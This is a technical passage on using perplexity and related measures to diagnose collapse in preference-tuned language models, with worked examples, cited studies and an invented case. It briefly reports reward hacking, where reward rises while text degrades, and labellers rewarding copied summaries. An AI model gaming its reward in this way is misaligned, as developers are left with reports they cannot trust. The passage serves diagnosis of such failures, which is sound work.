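$$-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi_0(v) = H(\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Tuning often makes a model more certain, and the resulting drop in entropy lowers sample perplexity. The tuned model's divergence from the base model raises sample perplexity, which therefore falls only when the drop in entropy is larger than the divergence.

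Self-perplexity is the exponential of $H(\pi)$ alone, because a model has no divergence from itself. Dividing sample perplexity by self-perplexity gives the exponential of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the same kind of divergence that RLHF penalises. A developer with both figures can estimate this divergence per token without further measurements.

Relative to the reference model, the log-perplexity of a chosen response $y_w$ with $T$ tokens changes by $-g(y_w)/T$, where $g(y_w)$ is the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's, as used in the DPO loss. This change therefore tracks likelihood displacement directly.

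The equations for samples hold only if the software draws from the model's full distribution. Many studies use nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a set total probability, such as 90%, and discards the less likely ones, which would raise perplexity. Before-and-after comparisons are still useful if both models use the same settings, but the ratio no longer gives the exact divergence.

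### A four-token example

Suppose the base model gives tokens A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Tuning changes these to 0.97 for A and 0.01 for each of the others. If the base distribution stands in for human text, the tuned model's cross-entropy on the corpus is

$$-0.5\log 0.97 - 0.5\log 0.01 = 2.318$$

and the base model's average surprise at the tuned model's samples is

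$$-0.97\log 0.5 - 0.01\log 0.25 - 0.02\log 0.125 = 0.728$$

The table splits both figures into entropy and divergence, in nats.

| Measurement | Entropy | KL divergence | Total | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one before tuning | 1.213 | 0 | 1.213 | 3.36 |
| Corpus perplexity after tuning | 1.213 | 1.105 | 2.318 | 10.15 |
| Sample perplexity after tuning | 0.168 | 0.560 | 0.728 | 2.07 |

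Corpus perplexity triples because the tuned model gives only 1% probability to tokens that appear often in the corpus. Sample perplexity falls because the tuned model nearly always outputs A, the token to which the base model already gave the highest probability. Someone who measured only sample perplexity might conclude that tuning had made the model more fluent.

The model's perplexity on the chosen response falls from 2 to 1.03 if the labellers preferred token A, but rises from 4 to 100 if they preferred token B.

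Other changes to the same base model produce different patterns.

| Tuned model | Corpus perplexity | Sample perplexity | Self-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.36 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| 97% on A, the most likely token | 10.15 | 2.07 | 1.18 |
| 97% on D, one of the least likely | 56.4 | 7.84 | 1.18 |
| 25% on each token | 4.00 | 4.76 | 4.00 |

Self-perplexity can't distinguish a model that always outputs something ordinary from one that always outputs something odd, but sample perplexity can in this example. The effect of spreading probability evenly looks small here only because the example has four tokens rather than tens of thousands.

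### Building a baseline

The tuned model and the baseline must score the same text, because perplexity varies widely between texts. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 9.86 per word on a mixture of web pages, academic papers, code and books. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports 37.25 for the same model on a set of separate English sentences. A researcher who compared a tuned model's score on the sentences with the base model's score on the mixture would see a nearly fourfold surge even if tuning had changed nothing.

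Much of this gap probably comes from differences in available context. A model can use all the preceding text to predict the thousandth word of a document, but it has almost no context at the start of an isolated sentence. Cutting a corpus into shorter pieces therefore raises perplexity for any model, so every model in a comparison should receive the same pieces.

Tokenisers can differ too, even between a base model and its tuned version, because developers sometimes add tokens or change the rules for splitting text. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the configuration files of the base, SFT and DPO models differed in these ways, so the researchers ran all 6,024 evaluation and preference texts through each tokeniser and confirmed that the token sequences were identical.

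If the token sequences differ, researchers can compare perplexity per word instead. Tjuatja and Neubig multiply the probabilities of a word's tokens to get the word's probability, which lets them compare models with different vocabularies. Perplexity per word is higher than perplexity per token. If a tokeniser splits 1,000 words into 1,300 tokens, a perplexity of 10 per token becomes about 20 per word.

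Base models have usually had little or no training on the chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models on numerical forecasts and avoids chat prompts entirely because the base models don't reliably follow them. For ordinary human text, it is simplest to leave the template out for all models. For chosen responses, every model should receive the same prompt and template, and only the response tokens should count towards the score. The tuned model should also be scored both with and without the template, because some damage might appear only when the model is answering a user.

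#### Which checkpoints to compare

A comparison with the base model alone can't show which stage of training raised perplexity. Suppose a base model has a corpus perplexity of 10, its SFT checkpoint 12 and the final DPO model 12.5. The total rise is 25%, but DPO raised perplexity only about 4% above the SFT checkpoint. If a control run that continued SFT for the same number of steps reached 12.4, the rise specific to DPO is the difference between the DPO model and the control, which is less than 1%.

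Public models often don't allow this breakdown. *Is Capability a Liability?* points out that Meta's post-training combines RLHF with instruction tuning, safety filtering and changes to the answer format, and that Meta doesn't release the intermediate checkpoints. The difference between a base model and its chat version is therefore the combined effect of all these steps.

*Every Part Has Its Role* (2026), which studies a different kind of post-training, compares the perplexity of each specially trained model with that of a matched ordinary model. This control separates the effect of the special training from that of more exposure to the same data. The study subtracts one perplexity from the other, but a ratio is easier to interpret because the importance of a difference depends on the starting perplexity. An increase of 4 adds 0.34 nats per token if perplexity started at 10, but only 0.04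 if it started at 100.

#### Averages and domains

A few samples with very high perplexity can dominate the mean. If 99 samples have a perplexity of 10 and one has a perplexity of 100,000, the mean is about 1,010 and the median is 10. Averaging the log-probabilities before taking the exponential gives about 11 if the samples are equally long.

The median, by contrast, can hide many bad samples. It would still be 10 if 40 of the 100 samples were gibberish. Researchers should therefore report the mean log-probability, the median and some high percentiles, and preferably the full distribution. They also need the same distribution for the base model, because it too produces some degenerate samples.

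The average can also hide damage in one kind of text. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) measures loss on 24 equally weighted parts of a held-out corpus, about 3.6 million tokens in total, and reports changes from the base model's loss of 1.4352 nats per token, a perplexity of about 4.2. If perplexity on one part rose elevenfold and the rest stayed the same, overall perplexity would rise by only about 10%. Researchers should therefore publish the results for each part as well as the average.

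Some of the text should be newer than the base model, which may have memorised parts of older text. Losing that memorised text would raise perplexity even if the model predicted new text as well as before. Li, Shi and colleagues included news stories and papers published after the models they tested.

For sample perplexity, the prompts, sampling settings and response lengths should also match. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports higher perplexities for text from instruction-tuned models and attributes them to shorter responses with a more varied vocabulary. One of the lowest perplexities in the same analysis was for a continuation made up of repetitions.

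### How much ordinary tuning changes perplexity

Perplexity usually rises somewhat even when tuning succeeds. Li, Shi and colleagues compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions tuned through RLHF on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, news, instructions and conversations with assistants. The tuned models had higher corpus perplexity on all nine, even the instructions and conversations, which resemble the data developers use for tuning.

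The tuned models had lower perplexity on their own samples than the base models had on theirs. When the tuned models continued their own text, their most likely token had an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with well below 70% for the base models. On human text, however, the tuned models were no more certain than the base models, and gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens.

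The tuned models ranked possible next words less accurately, so poor calibration alone does not explain their higher perplexity. The researchers had Llama 2 models predict the last word of short narrative passages and counted how many wrong words ranked above the right one. After tuning, the average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Further training on each collection of text did not close the perplexity gap.

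Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that this trade-off may be fundamental, because a model that writes long, coherent answers has to make its own future text predictable. This is plausible, but a comparison of a few finished models can't establish it. The models also went through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

More recently, Tjuatja and Neubig compared 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models with their tuned versions on about 80 million words. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train six models on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. They then sampled short continuations of toxic prompts in 17 languages and scored them with a separate multilingual model, mT5-XL. Because some samples had extreme perplexities, even before tuning,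 they took median perplexities and averaged them.

| Model | What the study scored | Before | After | Increase | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, chat version | Human text, per word | 9.86 | 13.91 | 41% | 0.34 |
| OLMo-2-7B, DPO version | Human text, per word | 9.80 | 12.76 | 30% | 0.26 |
| mGPT, 1.3B | Model's continuations | 18.74 | 23.68 | 26% | 0.23 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | Model's continuations | 18.56 | 25.38 | 37% | 0.31 |
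| BLOOM, 7.1B | Model's continuations | 19.07 | 21.59 | 13% | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | Model's continuations | 14.31 | 17.01 | 19% | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-8B | Model's continuations | 16.27 | 19.93 | 22% | 0.20 |
| Aya-23, 8B | Model's continuations | 15.84 | 18.32 | 16% | 0.15 |

The first two rows are corpus perplexities. The others are close to sample perplexity, but they were computed with mT5-XL instead of the base model, so they measure how unlikely the text is under mT5-XL rather than how far each model has moved from its starting point.

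These perplexity increases accompanied successful tuning. The share of prompts for which mGPT produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 47% to 4%. The larger BLOOM model scored about as well as before on three general benchmarks in four languages. A higher learning rate reduced toxicity further but also raised perplexity more.

These modest changes are averages. Tjuatja and Neubig found that the tuned models had higher perplexity overall than the base models but predicted some features of dialogue and conversation better.

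Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can produce the pattern from the four-token example. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked 16 solutions per problem on several maths benchmarks. As training went on, the tuned model's solutions fell in perplexity under the base model, while the base model's original solutions, right or wrong, rose in perplexity under the tuned model. The tuned model was concentrating on answers that were already likely under the base model.

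The increases in the table range from 13% to 41%, or 0.12 to 0.34 nats. A thousandfold surge is 6.9 nats, about 20 times the largest of these. The range is only a rough guide to what is normal, because it comes from eight comparisons. The table also includes only models that developers had released or researchers had trained with standard methods, so failed runs are probably underrepresented.

### Evidence from model editing

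The best direct test of corpus perplexity as a warning sign comes from model editing, which changes a model's weights to replace a single fact. Yang and colleagues found that one edit could ruin a model. For example, after an edit about the acquisition of Twitter, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J could no longer write coherent text.

Testing a model on many tasks after every edit would be slow, so Yang and colleagues examined whether perplexity could substitute for those tests. They collected 10,000 English sentences from sources such as books and Wikipedia and used 1,000 of them for this test. They edited GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B in various ways to produce 23 versions of each, with perplexities ranging from the original level to about 50,000. One Llama-2-7B version reached 9,613 after a single edit, about 258 times its original perplexity. Versions with higher perplexity performed worse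 on every task tested, up to six per model.

Perplexity also revealed failures that other checks missed. One common check tests whether an edited model still gives the same answers to unrelated questions. A GPT-2-XL model scored perfectly on this check, although its perplexity was 6,275 and it did little better than chance on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Another failed the check completely, but its perplexity and PIQA score were normal.

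The researchers counted a model as collapsed once its perplexity exceeded 1,000. In a separate experiment, they made 107 ordinary edits in a row to Llama-2-7B, using four methods, and found that serious damage starts at perplexities far below 1,000. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and Natural Questions tests factual knowledge.

| Editing method | Perplexity | PIQA | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
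|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 37.25 | 78.5% | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| ROME | 37.5 | 78.0% | 67.3% | 17.3% |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 1.2% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 2,170 | 57.6% | 0.02% | 0% |
| MEND | 44,600 | 51.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random guessing | – | 50% | 0% | 0% |

With MEMIT, log-perplexity rose by only about one nat per token, which would have left perplexity well below the 1,000 threshold, yet the model lost nearly all its ability to answer factual questions. A fixed threshold also allows some models to degrade more than others. Llama-2-7B's perplexity has to increase 27-fold to reach 1,000, while GPT-2-XL's, which starts at 68, has to increase only 15-fold.

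### Whether the result transfers to preference tuning

Some of this evidence should apply to preference tuning. A perplexity in the thousands on ordinary sentences means the model gives human text an extremely low probability, whether an edit or a preference loss caused the change. Such a model is unlikely to still write normally in the same setting.

Smaller increases in perplexity are harder to compare between edited and preference-tuned models. An edit is supposed to change one fact and nothing else, so any noticeable rise on unrelated text is a side effect. Preference tuning is meant to change how a model writes across many prompts, so better answers may come with some loss of accuracy on other text. A 41% increase would be worrying in an edited model, but Llama-2-7B's chat version had the same increase after tuning that developers considered successful.

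Yang and colleagues' correlations also cover a wide range of models, from working to completely broken, so a strong correlation doesn't mean that perplexity can rank models that all work. They recommend using perplexity to detect drastic changes, not to make precise comparisons. For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch and found that validation perplexity was barely related to task accuracy among post-trained models. Together, these results suggest that perplexity can reveal severe damage but is a poor guide to quality among working models.

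The choice of text to score also matters, because a preference-tuned model may fail only after a chat prompt, or only on responses like those in its training data. Yang and colleagues scored plain sentences, so a developer would need to measure perplexity in those settings as well.

None of these studies validated a perplexity threshold for preference tuning, and the 1,000 used for edited models is a poor candidate because perplexity depends on the text and the starting model. Validating a threshold would require measuring perplexity on fixed text for many preference-tuned models, from healthy to collapsed, and having people rate their samples. Until then, developers can repeat a healthy run with several random seeds, record how much log-perplexity varies in each domain, and investigate any run well outside that range. The MEMIT result suggests that developers should investigate even a rise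 of one nat per token on ordinary text, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

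## What perplexity misses, and how to diagnose a collapse

A perplexity check can miss a broken model or flag a healthy one, so developers also need to use other measurements and read what the model writes.

### Failures that leave perplexity low

Repetitive text often has a low sample perplexity, because each repeat makes the next one easier to predict. Suppose a sample is one odd token repeated 100 times. Under the base model, the first three copies have losses of 20, 10 and 5 nats, and the other 97 have losses of 0.1 nats each. The average is 0.45 nats per token, a perplexity of about 1.6. Ordinary text from the same base model, at 1.5 nats per token, would have a perplexity of 4.5, so the nonsense would score much better. Scoring the opening tokens separately would reveal the problem, since the first three average almost 12 nats.

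Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, report this pattern in a text generator that produces a whole passage in four steps. They fine-tuned the generator directly to write about politics or science, using a classifier's score as the reward. Perplexity under a separate model, GPT-2 Large, fell, and so did unigram entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses its words. (Five different words have a unigram entropy of 1.61 nats, while "red red red red blue" has 0.50.) Shin and colleagues interpret the joint fall as degenerate repetition, and their samples support this. The generator doesn't write token by token and the study used no preference labels, so it illustrates how perplexity can miss a collapse but can't show how common this is in preference tuning.

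Perplexity also can't show whether fluent text is any good. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe an accident at OpenAI in which a code change flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The two errors together left a working penalty and an inverted reward, so training in effect maximised

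$$-r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The optimum is the reference distribution reweighted by $\exp(-r/\beta)$, which favours natural text with the lowest possible reward. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training, so they noticed only after it had finished.

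The paper gives no perplexity for this model, but the perplexity of its samples would probably have looked normal because the penalty kept the text close to the reference model's. Anyone who read a few samples would have spotted the problem immediately. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller stop a run that has gone wrong.

### Reasoning failures and the preference margin

A model can also lose reasoning ability while its preference margin improves. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) used DPO to train Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B with 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1, for 200 steps per run. The models were then tested on 14 short problems, three of them on logic, by comparing the log-probabilities per token of right and wrong answers. In Llama-2-7B, runs with larger preference margins had lower logic scores (correlation −0.91), so a developer who chose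 the run with the largest margin would tend to choose one of the worst at logic.

This is a reason not to rely on the margin, but it isn't strong evidence of a general rule, because it rests on only three logic problems. Pollanen describes Llama's logic scores as flat across the runs, so the strong correlation is based on small differences. In Mistral, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.27.

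Pollanen also interprets β in the opposite way from most work on DPO, calling a larger β "higher alignment pressure" although a larger β normally keeps the model closer to its reference. Later, Pollanen returns to the usual interpretation and suggests that a KL-related effect may constrain training at high β. The reported margins are also hard to interpret, because training software commonly multiplies the margin by β before logging it. If Pollanen's margins include this factor, Mistral's margin of 1.4 at β = 0.0005 is a gap of 2,800 nats, while its margin of 8.3 at β = 0.1 is only 83 nats. The run with the larger reported margin would then have changed its log-probabilities much less.

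Mistral's average logic score was positive only at β values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 in the main series of runs, and at nearby settings its sign changed with the random seed. Scores also differed widely between problems. At β = 0.010 the average was 0.04, but the three scores were 2.38, −0.62 and −1.62. Pollanen contrasts the peak in GSM8K accuracy at β = 0.020 with "strongly negative" logic scores, but the average logic score at that setting was only −0.02.

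Pollanen describes the results as phase transitions and reports hysteresis, meaning that the outcome depends on the path taken to the final setting. Over five seeds, models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 had an average logic score of 0.29, while models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at β = 0.01 averaged −0.12. But the second group trained for twice as long, which could also explain the difference. Training a third group for all 400 steps at β = 0.01 would separate the effect of the path from that of the extra training.

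Pollanen did not measure perplexity. A model can get a syllogism wrong in perfectly ordinary English, however, so developers should test reasoning directly.

### Alarms from healthy models

Some perplexity surges come from the evaluation setup. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes runs in which the training reward rises while held-out scores fall because training and evaluation use different chat templates. The sign of this mismatch is a high rate of formatting errors in evaluation and none in training. Verma recommends recording a hash (a short fingerprint) of the final template with every run and using the same code to build prompts in both settings.

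A tokeniser mismatch can be worse, because the same token number may stand for different words in two models. Verma describes this in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities. If their vocabularies differ, the student never improves. Sample perplexity would likewise be meaningless if the base model scored the tuned model's token numbers with a different vocabulary.

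A single token with very high loss can also inflate perplexity, especially in a short answer. Suppose 19 tokens each have a loss of 1.5 nats, and the twentieth, a marker that ends the assistant's turn, has a loss of 40 because the base model has rarely seen it. The answer's perplexity is 31, compared with 4.5 without the marker. Listing the tokens with the highest loss quickly reveals this problem.

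Perplexity can also rise because the model has learned a new style. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) provide useful measurements in *One Token Away from Collapse*, although the "collapse" in their title is different from distribution collapse. They told instruction-tuned models to avoid commas, the word "the" or other common features of text. The models answered fluently but said much less. When commas were banned, for example, the average answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shrank from 685 tokens to 297.

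One plausible explanation was that thorough answers without commas are very improbable text. Another was that the models could write them but failed to plan them. To test this, the researchers had each model answer freely and then rewrite its answer without commas. They then measured the perplexity of all three versions under the corresponding base model.

| Model | Free answer | Short constrained answer | Rewritten answer | Rewrite relative to free answer | Length kept in rewrite |
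|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.15 times | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.51 times | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.54 times | 59% |

The rewrites were only 0.14 to 0.93 nats per token more surprising than the free answers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the models' failure to plan, not improbable text. They treat Qwen's larger increase in surprisal as a secondary cause of its weaker recovery.

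The rewriting experiment supports this conclusion well, since Llama and Mistral could clearly write long answers under the constraints. The argument from perplexity is weaker. The researchers write that the short answers were no more probable than the rewrites, but Mistral's short answers were more probable, with a perplexity of 2.2 against 2.8 for the rewrites. Length also complicates the comparison, because a short answer gives the base model less context for predicting each token, and Qwen's short answers were only 13% as long as its free ones. The test used only 20 constrained prompts per model.

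In the same figures, a simple style rule, writing without commas, raised the perplexity of Qwen's rewrites 3.28-fold, or 1.19 nats per token. That is more than the one-nat rise that deserves investigation on ordinary text, so a similar rise in sample perplexity doesn't prove that a model is damaged. One way to check is to add an instruction describing the new style to the prompt and have the reference model score the samples again. If most of the rise disappears and people still rate the answers highly, the style is the likely cause.

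### Measures to use alongside perplexity

Two measures of the model's most likely next tokens help to distinguish concentration from scattering. The first is the total probability of the top $k$ tokens. The second is the entropy among those tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one:

$$M_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i, \qquad H_k = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_i}{M_k}\log\frac{p_i}{M_k}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th most likely token. The table shows both measures for a model that starts with ten equally likely words.

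| Next-token distribution | Top-10 probability | Top-10 entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten words at 9% each, the rest spread over 30,000 | 90% | 2.30 |
| Ten words at 1% each, the rest spread over 30,000 | 10% | 2.30 |
| One word at 97%, nine at 0.2% each | 98.8% | 0.13 |

Scattering leaves the top-10 entropy unchanged here but sharply reduces the top-10 probability. Concentration does the opposite.

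In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) proposed a fall in either measure as a warning sign. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. They then used a reward model to compare the tuned models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other systems, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

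With DPO and IPO, top-10 entropy rose at first as the chosen responses became less likely, then fell. The turning point often coincided with the peak in answer quality. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the top-10 probability fell as quality declined. Shi and colleagues warn that such a flat distribution can make a model mix languages.

These signals take little compute and fit the two main forms of collapse, but the study doesn't establish a threshold or a false-alarm rate. The signals might also have appeared late in the ECHO runs, because the tokens that took over probably started far outside the top ten. Monitoring the shift in hidden states could reveal the problem sooner.

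Repetition counts are simple but easy to misread. Shi and colleagues counted distinct word sequences across a model's answers, and the count kept rising after quality had started to fall. Strings of random words would also score very well on this measure. Ziegler and colleagues measured repetition within each summary. Their tuned models repeated themselves very little, but those trained without supervised examples mostly copied sentences from the source. Counting word stems as well as exact sequences helps to catch models that cycle through the forms of one word.

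Developers should record the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, since the margin can grow while both fall. Shi and colleagues found that answers were best at intermediate log-probabilities, not where the chosen responses were most likely and the rejected ones least likely. A moderate fall in the chosen log-probability is therefore not enough by itself to justify stopping a run. KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from its reference, but the sign-flip case shows that a model can stay close to it and still write terrible content.

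An outside judge can catch such failures if it compares answers side by side. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score Llama's constrained answers one at a time, quality seemed to drop by only 3.5%. When it compared each one with the unconstrained answer, it rated thoroughness 23.4% lower. Ten human evaluators, who also compared answers in pairs, found a 27% drop. So the judge should be given the tuned and reference models' answers together, in random order.

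Human preferences can also be misleading. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiment, labellers preferred the tuned model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, even though the model mostly copied whole sentences. The researchers suspect that some labellers rewarded copying because looking for copied text was an easy way to check accuracy.

### Collapse signatures in reinforcement learning

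Verma's guide lists failures by the order and timing of the changes that developers see during training.

| Failure | Signs | Typical steps | Cause, according to Verma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Entropy falls from 0.4 to below 0.05, answers become identical and KL spikes | 20–50 | Updates limit the growth of unlikely tokens |
| Advantage collapse | All answers to a prompt get the same reward and gradients vanish | 30–80 | Prompts are too easy or too hard |
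| Late collapse | Training is stable for about 80 steps, then fails suddenly | 80–200 | The learning rate stays high while entropy falls |
| Repetition hacking | Reward holds or rises, KL rises, text becomes nonsense and a judge's score falls | 50–150 | The reward favours surface features and the KL penalty is weak |
| Length bias | Answers get longer while accuracy stalls | 100–200 | The loss favours long correct answers |
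| Reference drift | Reward and KL rise while held-out scores fall | 100–300 | The KL penalty is too weak |

Verma attributes entropy collapse to symmetric clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits each update. With a limit of 20%, an update stops pushing a token up once its probability has grown by 20%. A token at 1% can then rise only to 1.2%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. Likely tokens can gain far more probability, so the model explores less. Verma suggests raising the upper limit to about 28%, adding a small entropy bonus or lowering the learning rate.

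Entropy collapse and advantage collapse both reduce the spread of rewards within a group to zero, but you can tell them apart by reading the answers. The answers are nearly identical in entropy collapse, while in advantage collapse they may differ but are all right or all wrong. Advantage collapse stops learning but doesn't necessarily damage the distribution.

These numbers come from Verma's own runs on one or a few GPUs, with rewards that a program can check. They are not evidence about preference tuning, and the step counts depend on the learning rate, batch size and task. The guide is most useful for the patterns it describes, particularly a reward that rises while an independent score falls. DPO has no groups of sampled rewards to monitor, but developers who use it can still track entropy, KL and held-out quality.

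### A diagnostic procedure

1. Rule out an evaluation error. Run the reference model through the same pipeline and check that it reproduces its recorded baseline. Compare the exact token sequences and chat templates. In DPO, check that the loss on the first batch is close to 0.69. Then pass some clearly good and bad responses through the training code to check the sign of the reward.

2. Read samples. Use a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers with the reference model's. If 10% of a model's answers are broken, a random set of 50 has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one. If 1% are broken, the chance is only 39%, so rare failures require a larger set.

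3. Take the measures at every checkpoint, including the one before tuning. These are corpus and sample perplexity, top-10 entropy and probability, repetition, KL, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, a side-by-side judge and a few reasoning tests. Keep the texts, prompts and sampling settings the same.

4. Find the onset. Look for the first checkpoint at which a measure leaves the range seen in healthy runs. If the checkpoints are too far apart, resume from the last healthy one with the same data order and optimiser state, and save more often. Compare the onset with changes in the data and learning rate.

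5. Match the pattern to a form of collapse or another explanation, using the table below.

6. Run a causal test. Change only the suspected cause, and repeat the original and altered runs with several seeds. A measure that moved first may still be a symptom.

| Likely explanation | Corpus perplexity | Sample perplexity | Other signs | Useful test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token collapse | Usually surges | Often low once repetition starts | Top-10 entropy near zero; one token or word stem dominates | Subtract the average hidden-state shift |
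| Phrase loops | May stay normal | Low | More repeated phrases than in the reference model's text | Sample at random instead of always taking the most likely token |
| Diffuse degradation | Usually rises | High | Top-10 probability probably falls; few repeats | Retrain with standard DPO or fewer passes |
| Likelihood displacement alone | Near normal | Near normal | Chosen responses become less likely; samples remain good | Add a likelihood term and see whether quality changes |
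| Ordinary narrowing | Small rise | Often falls | Answers are similar but fit their prompts | Sample several prompts many times |
| Reward error or reward hacking | May stay normal | May stay normal | Reward is high; human ratings are poor | Check the reward's sign and use another judge |
| Lost reasoning ability | May stay normal | May stay normal | Fluent answers fail reasoning tests | Compare runs that differ only in the suspected setting |
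| Change of style | Small or moderate rise | Rises | People rate the answers highly | Add the style instruction and score again |
| Evaluation error | Often surges | Unreliable | The reference model also fails | Fix the pipeline and repeat |

The table combines the evidence above with the definitions of the measures. No study has validated the whole table, and one run can match several rows, so a match should only guide which causal test to run.

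### Control runs for conflicting rewards

If developers suspect two rewards conflict, they should train on each reward alone, on both together, and on both after removing the pairs that the rewards rank differently. A fifth run should remove the same number of pairs at random, because a smaller dataset could change the result by itself. All runs should start from the same model and use the same prompts and responses, so that only the labels and the removed pairs differ. Averaging the two rewards or losses, instead of adding them, keeps the combined signal on a similar scale.

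Developers should compare the runs twice, first after equal numbers of steps and then at equal KL divergence from the reference model. Conflicting labels limit the margin, so a combined run may look healthier after the same number of steps only because it has moved less from the reference. Comparing at equal KL removes this difference.

In reinforcement learning, developers can adjust β during training to reach the same KL. Ziegler and colleagues did this because runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference. They updated β with

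$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

The clip function keeps the error $e_t$ between −0.2 and 0.2, so β changes by at most 2% at each update. If the target is 8 nats and the current KL is 12, β rises by the full 2%. With DPO, it is simpler to save many checkpoints and compare those that have the same measured KL.

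When runs have equal KL, any difference in their sample perplexity reflects only a difference in entropy, so sample perplexity isn't enough to compare them. Corpus perplexity and human ratings are more informative in that case.

Conflict between rewards is a likely cause if no single reward causes collapse but the combination does, and if removing the conflicting pairs prevents the collapse while removing random pairs does not. If the difference disappears at equal KL, the combination probably caused the collapse by moving the model farther from the reference model. If a single reward also causes collapse, conflict isn't necessary, although it could still make the collapse worse.

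### An invented case

The following case is invented. A team tunes an SFT model on 10,000 response pairs, each labeled once for helpfulness and once for brevity. The two labels disagree on 18% of the pairs. The team gives both labels equal weight in a ranking loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens. After 1,200 steps, corpus perplexity is 6,000, compared with a recorded baseline of 12. The team suspects the conflicting labels.

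When the team runs the SFT model through the same pipeline, its perplexity is 30 instead of 12 because the evaluation script leaves out the token that marks the start of a text. Fixing the script restores the baseline of 12 and lowers the tuned model's perplexity to 2,400. That is still 200 times the baseline, so the evaluation error was not the main problem. Of 50 samples from the tuned model, 49 repeat the word "ledger", while the SFT model answers the same prompts normally.

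The team then measures the saved checkpoints.

| Step | Corpus perplexity | Sample perplexity | KL (nats per token) | Top-10 entropy (nats) | Repetitive samples | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 1% | 58% |
| 200 | 13 | 4.8 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 1% | 78% |
| 400 | 14 | 5.2 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 2% | 87% |
| 600 | 60 | 9.0 | 1.05 | 0.8 | 15% | 91% |
| 800 | 640 | 2.1 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 88% | 94% |
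| 1,200 | 2,400 | 1.4 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 98% | 96% |

Sample perplexity rises when "ledger" first appears in unsuitable places, then falls once whole samples repeat it. KL per token rises and falls the same way, because the SFT model also assigns high probability to another "ledger" when the context is full of them. At step 1,200, KL is only slightly higher than at step 400, and ranking accuracy is at its highest. Someone who looked only at the final values of these three metrics could easily approve this model.

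The damage starts between steps 400 and 600. The team resumes from step 400, saves every 20 steps and finds that corpus perplexity leaves its healthy range at step 500. The data and learning rate don't change at that step. The pattern matches single-token collapse, but conflict could still be the cause, so the team trains the control runs. To compare runs at equal KL, it uses the first checkpoint where KL reaches 0.2 nats per token.

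| Training labels | Corpus perplexity at step 1,200 | Repetitive samples at step 1,200 | Corpus perplexity at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 3,100 | 99% | 14 |
| Brevity alone | 1,900 | 97% | 14 |
| Both | 2,400 | 98% | 14 |
| Both, conflicting pairs removed | 2,700 | 98% | 14 |
| Both, random pairs removed | 2,300 | 98% | 14 |

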